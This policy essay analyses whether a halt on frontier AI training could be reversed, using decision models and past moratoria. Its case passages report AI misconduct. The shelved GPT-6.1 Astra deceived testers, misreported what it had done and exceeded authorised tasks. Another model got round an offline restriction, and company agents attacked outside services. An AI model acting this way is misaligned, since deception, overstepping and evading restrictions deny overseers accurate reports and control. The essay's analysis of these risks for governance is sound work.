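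Other tests suggest that the most advanced capabilities spread more slowly. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The British and American institutes later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that outperformed GLM-5.2. One test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting 41 flaws found in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in offensive cyber tasks. However, its safeguards did not block such work, so users could make full use of its abilities.

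These lags suggest how quickly a voting body would have to act. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January and its dangers become clear in June. With a four-month lag, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model in May, but with a seven-month lag, the body would have until August to act. A body that met once a year could easily miss either date.

Epoch and AISI measured the lag while developers were free to keep training, so a renewed halt could delay an equivalent model beyond four months after a release. If the halt also stopped the developers who were behind, they could catch up only by theft, by violating the halt, or by improving the models they already had. The figures therefore indicate how long the body might have to restore an effective halt. If nobody has stolen or published the weights by the time the halt returns, governments can still prevent the capability from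 spreading further.

Once a model is published, even control over large data centres may not be enough to stop people using it. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so inspectors who can find every large training run might still be unable to find the copies of an older model that people use at home.

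### Publishing the methods

A company can delete a model, but its researchers will still know how they made it, and so will other developers who have read about the method. Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption that technology never goes backwards therefore fits training methods better than models.

If companies keep a method secret, a stop may limit how far it spreads. Secrecy probably won't last, because employees move to other companies, and a rival who learns only that a method worked knows which line of research to try. But a developer who knows the method still needs a great many chips to train a frontier model with it. Gan notes that regulators can detect and monitor computing power, so governments could restore a halt even after the methods had spread.

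Halting training again could not restore the old margin of safety. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given capability, inspectors have to look for training runs half as large. This loss is permanent, but resumption causes it only to the extent that researchers would not have found the method during a halt. They would probably have found some such methods anyway, since safety research and work on existing models would continue.

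### Data centres, customers and rivals

Resuming training also gives companies and investors a financial interest in continuing it. Companies build data centres for the next training run, and investors lend money expecting it to happen. If the body restores the halt, that money will already have been spent, and they may lose a great deal of it. But the data centres can still serve customers or run safety research, so the loss would be smaller than the construction cost, and governments could compensate investors for part of it.

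Customers' dependence on a new model matters mainly if the body wants the model withdrawn, because a renewed halt on training would let them keep using it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models firms that choose between human workers and AI on cost, including the cost of risk. In this model, once AI becomes cheaper than a particular worker, the firm doesn't go back to that worker as long as conditions stay the same. New regulation could change the conditions, and the paper says that "irreversibility is not absolute". The result also assumes that firms can switch at almost no cost, but a hospital that had reorganised its work around a model would need time to hire and train people before it could stop using the model.

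Some customers might never switch back. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that it may be impossible to end the use of language models in secondary schools, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. That is a conjecture, and schools can ban devices. Still, a body that waits until millions of people rely on a model will find it much harder to get governments to withdraw it.

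Rivals may be the most serious of the obstacles that make resumed training difficult, but not impossible, to undo. The halt would end for every country that joined it, and restoring it would require all of them to stop again while some are ahead. The AI Futures Project, which Gan cites, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A country six months behind might refuse to stop because a renewed halt would keep it in second place, and the leader might refuse because it expects the rival to cheat. The countries agreed to a halt once and could do so again, but a comparable model might become public before they do.

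Deleting weights and switching off chips would still be possible, but dependent customers, worried investors and competing states reduce the chance that governments will order it in time. If the order comes late, someone may already have stolen or published the weights.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies can withhold a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but in late September it shelved the release, at least for a while, because the model had not met its safety standards. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than the previous model, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking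 for instructions. The Free Press Journal describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

There is evidence about training too. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate run on 20 September, in which a model that was supposed to work offline got round the restriction. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use by its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

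The Astra decision shows that a company can cancel a planned release, but it offers much less evidence about whether training can be undone. OpenAI had already trained the model and used it in tests, and neither Rai nor Mint reports that the company deleted the weights. Mint reports that OpenAI is working on safety before it releases Astra or later models, which suggests that release remains possible. Even if OpenAI never releases Astra, someone could steal the weights, and the company's researchers still know how they trained the model.

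The stopped run is better evidence that training itself can be interrupted. Mint doesn't report any lasting damage from the delay of two and a half hours, but the same delay could be far too long if a more capable model escaped control. The incident also involved one company stopping its own work, which is much easier than getting several governments to stop many companies.

Both examples also involve faults that OpenAI noticed. If a model hid its faults well enough to pass every test, the company would have no reason to withhold it, and there would be no news story about a shelved release. We can therefore learn from successful stops that companies can act on a warning, but not how often they would get one.

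A body that sets the terms of resumption could let companies train a stronger model but forbid them to publish its weights or offer it to customers. Theft and loss of control would remain dangers, but the weights would not spread permanently through open release, and outside customers would not come to depend on the model. This is one reason to consider staged resumption.

### How reversibility changes the evidence bar

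The baseline example, in which safe training is worth 100 now or 90 after a wait and unsafe training costs 200, assumes that nobody can undo a harmful resumption. Let *r* be the probability that the body can undo one completely, so that the outcome is 0 instead of −200. The expected loss from unsafe training is then 200(1 − r). Waiting still costs 10 if training is safe, so

evidence bar = 200(1 − r) / [200(1 − r) + 10].

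| Probability of undoing the harm (r) | Odds of safety needed to resume now | Evidence bar | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 95.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.99 | 1 to 5 | 16.7% | 2.0% |

An even chance of undoing the harm (r = 0.5) halves the odds required but lowers the bar by only 4.3 percentage points. The bar falls sharply only when undoing the harm becomes very reliable. At r = 0.9, the bar is 66.7 percent and the break-even probability has fallen to 16.7 percent. The original break-even probability was also 66.7 percent, but that match is a coincidence.

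Acemoglu and Lensman include the same idea in a model of technology adoption. If the new technology proves disastrous, each sector of the economy that uses it has a probability η of being unable to switch back, so η corresponds to 1 − r. A sector should adopt the technology only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, which is proportional to η. They also assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption even if η stays the same.

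Their η is an assumption, as is Koh and Sanguanmoo's choice to rule out reversal altogether. A body could roughly estimate r by asking what has to go right. Somebody must notice the harm in time, governments must agree to stop, and the stop must reach every copy of the model. If each step has a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, r is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the bar is 84.4 percent.

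Sunk costs should be counted separately, because scoring a reversed resumption as 0 assumes that undoing it is free. If the body can undo a harmful resumption nine times in ten, but each reversal costs 20 in idle data centres and disrupted customers, the expected loss is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 20, or 38, and the bar rises from 66.7 percent to 79.2 percent.

A single value of r can be misleading if small harms are easier to undo than large ones, as seems likely. A developer can withdraw a faulty product that harms some customers, but a model that has escaped human control may do far more damage and may be impossible to withdraw. Suppose that unsafe training would cause a loss of 20 in nine cases out of ten and a loss of 1,820 in the tenth, so the average loss is still 200. If the body can undo all of the small harms and none of the large ones, it succeeds nine times in ten, but the expected loss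 falls only from 200 to 182. The bar is then 94.8 percent, almost the same as when nothing could be undone. Delegates who want to use a high r to justify resumption therefore need to show that governments could reverse the worst outcomes, since these may account for most of the expected loss.

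## What a halt would teach, and what only training can teach

The irreversibility argument holds only if the halt produces new information, a condition that the OECD chapter on quasi-option value lists alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. The baseline example assumed that one period would reveal everything, but a real halt might reveal much less.

*Learning by waiting* means getting information while the halt is in force. Researchers can examine existing models, design better tests and study the accidents those models cause. *Learning by doing* means getting information that only further training can produce. For example, nobody could have run the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra if a halt had stopped the company from training the model.

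The line between what a halt would teach and what only training can teach isn't sharp. During a halt, researchers can compare existing models of different strengths and extend the trend to a stronger one. If the trend is smooth, they may learn a good deal about a model that doesn't exist yet. But a dangerous ability may appear suddenly, and then researchers couldn't predict it from the trend.

### When development produces the information

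Arrow and Fisher assumed what Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning, in which the same information arrives whether or not development goes ahead. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, pointed out that development may itself produce the information, and that developing can then be the choice that has quasi-option value. For example, a company may be able to find out whether a valley holds ore only by digging, and what it learns from one small shaft can help it decide about the rest of the valley.

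The shaft has to be small, though. A company that dug up the whole valley would learn exactly how much ore was there, but too late to decide whether to dig. Similarly, suppose that fully resuming frontier training revealed within a week whether it was safe. In the baseline example nobody can undo a harmful resumption, so if training proved harmful, the body would still lose 200 despite finding out quickly. Freeman's point therefore supports a limited trial much better than it supports lifting the halt outright.

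Fisher and Hanemann replied that the positive quasi-option value of waiting is "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning. But that value may be too small to outweigh the losses from delay, so the body also needs to know how much it would learn by waiting.

### How much a halt has to reveal

Let q be the probability that a one-period halt reveals whether training is safe. Otherwise, the body learns nothing. As before, safe training is worth 100 now or 90 after a wait, and unsafe training is worth −200.

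Consider a body confident enough to resume after the wait even if it has learned nothing. If training is safe, waiting costs it 10. If training is unsafe, waiting saves it 200 with probability q. The evidence bar is therefore

200q / (200q + 10).

This gives 95.2 percent when q is 1 and 90.9 percent when q is 0.5. When q is 0.1, the formula gives 66.7 percent, but it no longer applies. After an uninformative wait, the gain has shrunk to 90 and resuming breaks even at 69 percent, so a body less confident than that would refuse to resume. Waiting is then worth only 0.1 × 90p, or 9p, and resuming now is better than waiting when p is above 68.7 percent.

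These figures cover only one wait. A body that learned nothing could extend the halt and try again. Suppose it can do so indefinitely, and that each period brings the same chance of an answer and destroys a tenth of the remaining gain.

| Chance that one period reveals the truth (q) | Evidence bar with one wait | Evidence bar with repeated waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 0.5 | 90.9% | 91.7% |
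| 0.1 | 68.7% | 79.2% |
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Halving q from 1 to 0.5 barely changes the bar. Even mediocre research justifies a high bar when the loss from unsafe training is twenty times the loss from delaying one period. At q = 0.1 the argument for waiting is much weaker, although waiting repeatedly restores some of its strength.

The bar also depends on what the research can show. If researchers have an even chance of exposing a danger when there is one, but can never prove that training is safe, the bar is still 90.9 percent. If they have an even chance of proving safety when training is safe, but can never expose a danger, the bar is 78.4 percent. A body that already leans towards resuming gains most from research that might change its mind, so during a halt it should spend more on looking for dangers than on trying to confirm safety.

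The rules of the halt also affect q. Gan assumes that a company developing at full speed gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research. Giving safety research all of it, 20 times as much, would speed up learning only about 2.7 times, because returns diminish. If the company instead used all its computing power to serve customers, learning would continue at half the usual speed, since staff can still learn from the models they operate.

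Suppose Gan's multipliers for how fast research produces protection also apply to how fast it produces answers. If the usual pace of research gives a one-in-five chance of an answer per period, a halt that puts every chip into safety research has a 46 percent chance, and a halt that uses chips only to serve customers has an 11 percent chance. With one wait, the bar for resuming training is about 90 percent in the first case and 69 percent in the second. A treaty that stopped training but ignored what companies did with the idle chips could therefore lose most of the case for continuing the halt.

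### Learning from the passage of time

Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that doesn't know whether a new technology will lead to a disaster, and learns as time passes without one. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date, so every quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming ("no news is good news"). If μ is the probability of an eventual disaster and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to extend it as confidence grows.

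Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance of disaster. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. By their formula, the chance of disaster falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years without one and to 3.3 percent after 40. Under the best plan, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

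These long delays depend on the assumption that news arrives equally fast however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity, though they add that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is used everywhere. They also acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to future work.

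The assumption is hard to carry over to a halt on frontier training. A model that nobody has trained can't cause a disaster, so ten years without one under a halt would be evidence about the models already in use, but very little evidence about whether the next model is dangerous. Delegates would be making a mistake if they grew more willing to resume each year merely because nothing had gone wrong. Their willingness should depend on the results of research, so the length of the halt matters less than the work done during it.

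### Safety research before development

Gan calculates what such work could achieve. Under a policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, companies stop advancing once they have an AI that fully automates software engineering, and put all their computing power into safety research for a year. They then follow the full-speed development path a year late, with most of their enlarged computing power still on safety research. The policy takes 30 months in total, compared with 18 at full speed.

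The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent under this policy and 75 percent at full speed. Customers receive no service for the 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would have had. Gan calculates the 8 percent by assuming that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as the scenario's central figure, the lowest productivity at which the policy stays within its limit on monthly risk. The 75 percent assumes the central figure, so the comparison, if anything, understates the policy's advantage.

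The 75 percent, the 18 months and the effect of safety research all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says they aren't estimates. Other forecasts are much lower. Gan cites the group Samotsvety Forecasting, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk, a large cut in that risk would still be worth something, but 30 months without AI services would be much harder to justify.

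The regulator in the model commits to a rule beforehand and never changes it, so the fall from 75 to 8 percent isn't option value. But the calculation gives an idea of what better evidence would be worth. A regulator who knew that research was as productive as the central figure could use a policy with 7.5 months of learning instead of 12, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year value instead of 13.

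Learning first isn't always best, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and lessons from early models may not apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities by starting a year-long pause, in which companies switch their development computing power to safety, at different points on the full-speed path. In the basic scenario, pausing at the very beginning is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. The beginning is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If instead half of all safety knowledge becomes useless along the way, the best start is month 2.1, but this is barely better than starting at once.

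When both things happen together, the best time to start a pause moves to month 9.2. Even then, waiting for better models to study lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. By about month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good in the basic scenario, because the models in use are already dangerous and little development remains that the new knowledge could make safer. A late pause also can't undo an earlier breach of a limit on monthly risk.

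For the body deciding on resumption, "we will learn more from a stronger model" is therefore not enough to justify training one. Advocates of training have to show that the stronger model would make research much more productive and that present knowledge will go out of date. They also have to account for the danger that builds up on the way to that model.

### Learning that needs a new model

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the opposite case to Acemoglu and Lensman's. In his two-period model, people discover harm only by using AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI, so the planner learns nothing if no one adopts it.

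Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. The first period of full adoption is then worth 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, so a planner who considered only that period would refuse. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. With probability 0.7 it is safe and brings another 1 in the second period, and otherwise the planner abandons it. Ignoring discounting, the two periods together are worth −0.2 + 0.7, or 0.5, so the planner should adopt AI to find out. If the planner couldn't abandon it, a harmful AI would cause a net loss of 3 in the second period, and full adoption would be worth −0.4 over the two periods.

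Gans finds that when learning comes through use, irreversibility leads optimistic and pessimistic planners to make more similar choices. The optimist, who would have adopted AI anyway, becomes more cautious because some of the adoption can't be undone. The pessimist, who would have refused, may adopt a little in order to learn, unless the chance of harm is too high. When learning happens in the laboratory instead, the optimist still delays, but the pessimist has no reason to adopt early.

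If the missing evidence can come only from training, delegates who want to lift the halt entirely and those who want to keep it for good both have some reason to agree on a small step. That agreement depends on the small step being informative, however, and in Gans's model a small step is less likely to reveal harm. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which can do visible damage and still leave time for a response. His model fits less well where the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, because learning by doing then comes too late.

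Companies can avoid part of this problem by testing a new model in the laboratory before releasing it. Gans thinks laboratory learning works when a product behaves the same way there as in the world, but is less good at showing how people will change their behaviour once they have the product. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall", a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the actual system, because they can then probe its failures and build oversight around it. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by perhaps another year of quick progress before the easier problems run out.

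Bostrom's pause comes after companies have built the system and before they deploy it widely. A halt on frontier training stops the process earlier, so it gives up the windfall but avoids the risk of theft or escape during training. Bostrom prefers short pauses largely because of the deaths he expects while the world waits. The windfall is a separate argument, and it would still matter to a delegate who thought delay did little harm.

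Bostrom then adds tests to the model. A newly built system has one of seven possible risks of catastrophe, from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Safety work gradually reduces the risk, and developers run a test each time it has fallen by another 20 percent. A system with risk r fails the test with probability r. The decision-maker uses the results so far to decide whether to launch or keep working.

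The average risk starts at 50 percent. If safety work doesn't change the system's risk, one pass lowers the average to about 20 percent and one failure raises it to about 80 percent. Later passes lower it less, and the system would have to pass eight tests in a row to bring the average below the 4.8 percent that the baseline bar allows. As Bostrom points out, tests like these can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. If the tests share a blind spot, eight passes might provide little more evidence than one.

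When the system can be tested, the best plan is to let the results determine the launch date. In Bostrom's simulations, the decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. A halt with a fixed end date can't adapt in this way, and neither can an indefinite halt with no agreed tests. Bostrom notes that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results, which is the Relevance premise.

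### A speed limit that responds to evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo model both kinds of learning together. Information depends on how far a company has advanced the technology and how much time has passed, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect might become visible only after the technology has stayed at a certain level for a while. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is biased towards going further because it captures more of the gains than society does or bears less of the harm.

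They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the company may advance the technology by each date and changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now.

The adaptive limit gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns and however strong its bias. If the company runs at the cap, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the company goes slower, it must have seen a reason for restraint strong enough to outweigh its bias, and society benefits too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace it later. That is attractive for a body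 that can't bind its future members.

In these terms a halt is a speed limit of zero, which is right whenever the regulator, given what it knows, would choose not to advance. The model doesn't identify when that is. The guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the company, but it doesn't protect against a bad estimate of the danger, and it assumes that the company can't exceed the cap. The result favours a hard limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, but the regulator still has to work out where to set it.

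In *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain why the limit should be hard. They study a company that grows slightly more confident as long as nothing goes wrong. Under a tax on research, the company may continue when the regulator, seeing the same evidence, would stop, and the harm to society can be arbitrarily large. A fixed quota prevents this because the company must stop when it reaches the quota, whatever it believes. Until then, it is free to respond to what it learns.

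### A staged trial

*Staged resumption* applies the same idea to the halt. The body lifts the halt in small steps, and it can stop each step and learn from it. It might first license one training run slightly beyond the current frontier, with inspectors on site and a ban on releasing the model. It would vote on the next step only after seeing the test results.

Suppose a trial always shows whether training is safe. If it is safe, full resumption follows one period late and is worth 90. If it is unsafe, the body stops, and the loss is only 20. The trial's expected value is 90p − 20(1 − p), or 110p − 20.

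If the halt would reveal nothing, staying halted is worth 0, and the trial is better once p exceeds 20/110, or 18.2 percent. Full resumption is worth 10 more than the trial if training is safe and 180 less if it is unsafe, so it beats the trial only when the odds of safety are better than 18 to 1, or p exceeds 94.7 percent. The trial is the best choice when p is between about 18 and 95 percent.

So critics who say that a halt teaches nothing have a good argument against prolonging it, but not a good one for ending it at once. If a trial is available, the bar for full resumption stays almost as high as in the baseline example, where the halt revealed everything.

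The trial looks less urgent if the halt does produce evidence. Suppose one more period of halt has an even chance of revealing whether training is safe, and the body can still run the trial afterwards if it doesn't. Waiting then has an even chance of avoiding the loss of 20 if training is unsafe, and an even chance of losing 10 if it is safe. Running the trial now is better only if p is above 66.7 percent. A trial is also partly irreversible, so the argument for waiting applies to it on a smaller scale.

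*Pilot Early, Commit Late* reaches a similar condition for businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. In its model, a pilot beats waiting only if what the business learns is worth more than the pilot costs and carries over to the full system. By the same reasoning, a frontier training trial so small and well guarded that it resembles work on existing models would be safe but might reveal nothing new.

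### If the trial cannot be stopped

The businesses in that model can always abandon a pilot, and can lose no more than they spent on it. The paper cites a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the downside is limited and the later choice is genuine. Frontier training may meet neither condition, since even a stopped run leaves behind know-how and perhaps stolen weights.

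Let s be the probability that the body can stop an unsafe trial in time. If it can't, the loss is the full 200.

| Probability of stopping an unsafe trial (s) | Expected loss if training is unsafe | Trial beats a halt that reveals nothing from | Full resumption beats the trial from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18.2% | 94.7% |
| 0.9 | 38 | 29.7% | 94.2% |
| 0.5 | 110 | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 200 | 69.0% | any probability |

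A trial that misses the danger does as much harm as one that nobody can stop, because the body goes on to full resumption and still loses 200. If the tests expose an unsafe model nine times in ten, and the body then stops nine times in ten, the chance of both is 81 percent. At that rate, the trial beats the halt only if the probability of safety is above 37.6 percent. It still beats full resumption over a wide range of probabilities, but a body that puts the probability of safety at 30 percent should refuse a trial it would have approved if the trial were certain to work.

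Making the steps smaller doesn't reduce the danger by itself. In Gan's accounting, the danger of advancing depends on how far the frontier moves, not how quickly. If each of ten steps carries a 2 percent risk and the body approves them all regardless of results, the total risk is about 18 percent. Staging helps only when a bad result at one step prevents the next. The body could approve the next step anyway for ordinary political reasons, since each success gives companies more to lose from a stop and gets delegates used to voting yes.

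The worst outcomes are also likely to be the hardest to stop. Suppose again that unsafe training would cause a loss of 20 in nine cases out of ten and 1,820 in the tenth, where the model escapes control. If a trial cuts the smaller loss to 2 but leaves the larger one unchanged, its expected loss when training is unsafe is 183.8. The trial is then better than a halt that reveals nothing only if the probability that training is safe is above 67.1 percent. Full resumption is better than such a halt above 66.7 percent, and by 67.1 percent it is also better than the trial, so the trial is never the best choice. Before approving a trial, delegates would therefore need evidence that its safeguards could contain an escape, and they would have to gather that evidence during the halt.

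## How hard a halt is to lift, and to keep

The calculations so far assume that a body that waits a year can then lift the halt. Critics of halts doubt this. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that a pause in AI development could become an indefinite ban. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would adopt legal restrictions that have no fixed expiry date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. By advanced AI he meant AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply.

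That very wide range is a personal judgement. Barnett was also estimating whether long restrictions would come about, at a time when there were none. A body that already runs a halt is past the hardest political step, so on his reasoning its restrictions should be more likely to last over ten years than he estimated.

### The case that a halt would not end

Barnett described three routes to an indefinite ban. Governments could write one into law from the start, or they could adopt a short halt and keep extending it. Germany shut its oldest reactors for a planned three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but they never restarted, and the last German nuclear plants closed in 2023. The third route is for regulators to tighten the rules until hardly anyone can build a technology, even though it remains legal. Barnett's example is nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has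 barely grown since 1990.

Barnett also thought a temporary halt would continue by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. If the main worry is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, passing a test proves little. He doubted that developers could provide such proof within decades. A body that demanded it could therefore impose a permanent ban without voting for one.

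The longer a halt lasts, the more frightening it may be to lift. If chips keep improving while training is paused, companies could make a sudden leap in capability as soon as the halt ends. Delegates who foresee this will hesitate to lift the halt, and each year they delay makes the leap bigger.

Neither argument shows that a halt has to last forever. The evidence bar in the baseline example is 95.2 percent, which is demanding but a long way from proof. The body could also prevent a sudden leap by limiting the size of the first training runs after the halt, however many chips companies own. But both replies work only if the body decides what it will accept before the halt has lasted long. A vague promise to resume "when it is safe" doesn't answer Barnett's objection.

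### Why rules outlast their reasons

A rule can survive because a minority can block its repeal, but it can also survive under simple majority voting. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them, even if they are rational and don't mind risk, because many can't tell in advance whether they will benefit.

Suppose that 100 states vote on lifting the halt. Resumption would make 60 of them better off by 5 points each and 40 worse off by 3 points each. Forty states already know that they would gain. The other 60 know only that 20 of them would gain and 40 would lose, so each has an expected loss of a third of a point. They vote no, and the motion fails by 60 to 40. If the halt were lifted anyway, the 60 states that gained would vote to keep it lifted.

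Fernandez and Rodrik call this a bias towards the status quo because voters can repeal a reform that most of them turn out to dislike, but if they reject one that most of them would have liked, they never find out. If resuming frontier training turned out to be a mistake, though, it might be impossible to correct, so a bias against resuming could protect the world as well as hold it back.

A halt benefits the officials who enforce it, and companies that already own the best models may also prefer it because it stops newcomers from training better ones. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that critics of government intervention in AI have warned that it could mainly protect incumbent companies and their profits. It is hard to predict whether these companies would push to keep a halt, because they would probably also expect to win if training resumed.

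Lost skills can delay resumption even after everyone has agreed to it. When Britain began work on its Astute submarines after a gap in the 1990s, the shipyard had lost so many experienced designers that it needed help from an American builder. A halt on frontier training should erode skills less, since work on existing models would continue, but nobody would get practice at very large training runs.

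Bostrom describes another form of inertia, which doesn't depend on interest groups or lost skills. He compares it to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date for a powerful AI arrives, the people in charge think "not today", and they think the same on the next date. This can happen without anyone being inconsistent. People who are neither very old nor very sick have good reason to put off a risky launch by decades, and by then a new group of the same age will be in charge, with the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A body overseeing a worldwide halt would have that discretion.

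Bostrom thinks the pause least likely to become permanent is one in which a leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends when a rival catches up. An international ban carries the highest risk, since tight enforcement would stop AI development everywhere. He also thinks a government moratorium that technical officials designed is less likely to become permanent than one that grew out of a mass movement against AI, because such a movement may make the idea of superintelligence shameful.

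### What earlier moratoria suggest

Four moratoria on other activities show how much the terms of a halt can vary.

| Moratorium | Who could lift it | Condition for lifting it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments (1974) | Scientists, at a conference | Agreement on precautions | About 7 months |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research (2014) | The federal government | A new policy for reviewing projects | 3 years and 2 months |
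| Commercial whaling (agreed in 1982, in force from 1986) | Three quarters of the voting members of the International Whaling Commission | None fixed, but a review of whale stocks by 1990 | About 40 years so far |
| New nuclear plants in California (1976) | The state's Energy Commission, or the legislature by repeal | A proven, federally approved way to dispose of the waste permanently | Condition unmet after 50 years |

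In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work go ahead with safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

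Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had a procedure for reviewing such projects. In May 2025 President Trump started a second pause, suspending funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written a new policy.

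The whaling moratorium began as a temporary measure. Members of the International Whaling Commission promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and consider new catch limits. The commission's scientists developed a way to calculate safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to allow commercial whaling. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling too.

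Voting rules alone don't explain why these halts are hard to lift. In 2018 Japan proposed a way back to commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27, so the proposal would have failed even without the three-quarters rule. Many members had come to oppose whaling as such, whether or not the stocks had recovered. In California, the legislature can repeal the ban on new nuclear plants by an ordinary majority. Much of the difficulty there comes from the condition for lifting the ban. The state can't meet it alone, because it depends on a federal solution for nuclear waste, and the United States still has no permanent disposal site for spent fuel from power plants.

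The two short moratoria had conditions for lifting them that the people in charge could meet themselves, by writing guidelines or a review policy. A body overseeing an AI halt could likewise choose conditions that researchers and inspectors are able to meet. But a condition that is easy to meet may be too weak. The Asilomar scientists were regulating their own research, and their decision turned out well partly because the experiments were less dangerous than some of them had feared.

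A long moratorium may still be serving its purpose. People who think nobody should build reactors without a place for the waste will see California's rule as working, and opponents of whaling say the same of the whaling ban. To attribute a moratorium's length to inertia, one has to show that it outlasted the reasons for it, which is much harder than measuring how long it lasted.

These cases, like Barnett's examples, are also a selected sample. People remember moratoria that caused a long fight or ended in a famous meeting, and forget the hundreds of local building moratoria that expire on time. Counting well-known moratoria therefore can't tell us how likely an AI halt is to become permanent. In addition, none of these four moratoria covered a technology in which the leading military powers were competing.

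An expiry date, the obvious protection against inertia, doesn't always work. In 1998 the US Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote, but each time the people who benefited from the ban were better organised than those who wanted it to end.

### The company pauses of 2026

The two leading American developers both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026 and then restarted most of it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also attacked four other, unnamed services. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training systems better and expanded its monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra*. It then went back to smaller-scale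 work under stricter controls.

OpenAI held back its larger reinforcement learning runs for longer because it wanted higher standards of safety and security in place first. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error and gets a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Earlier that month, it had said that a significant number of its training and testing jobs were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It chose to move safety research first.

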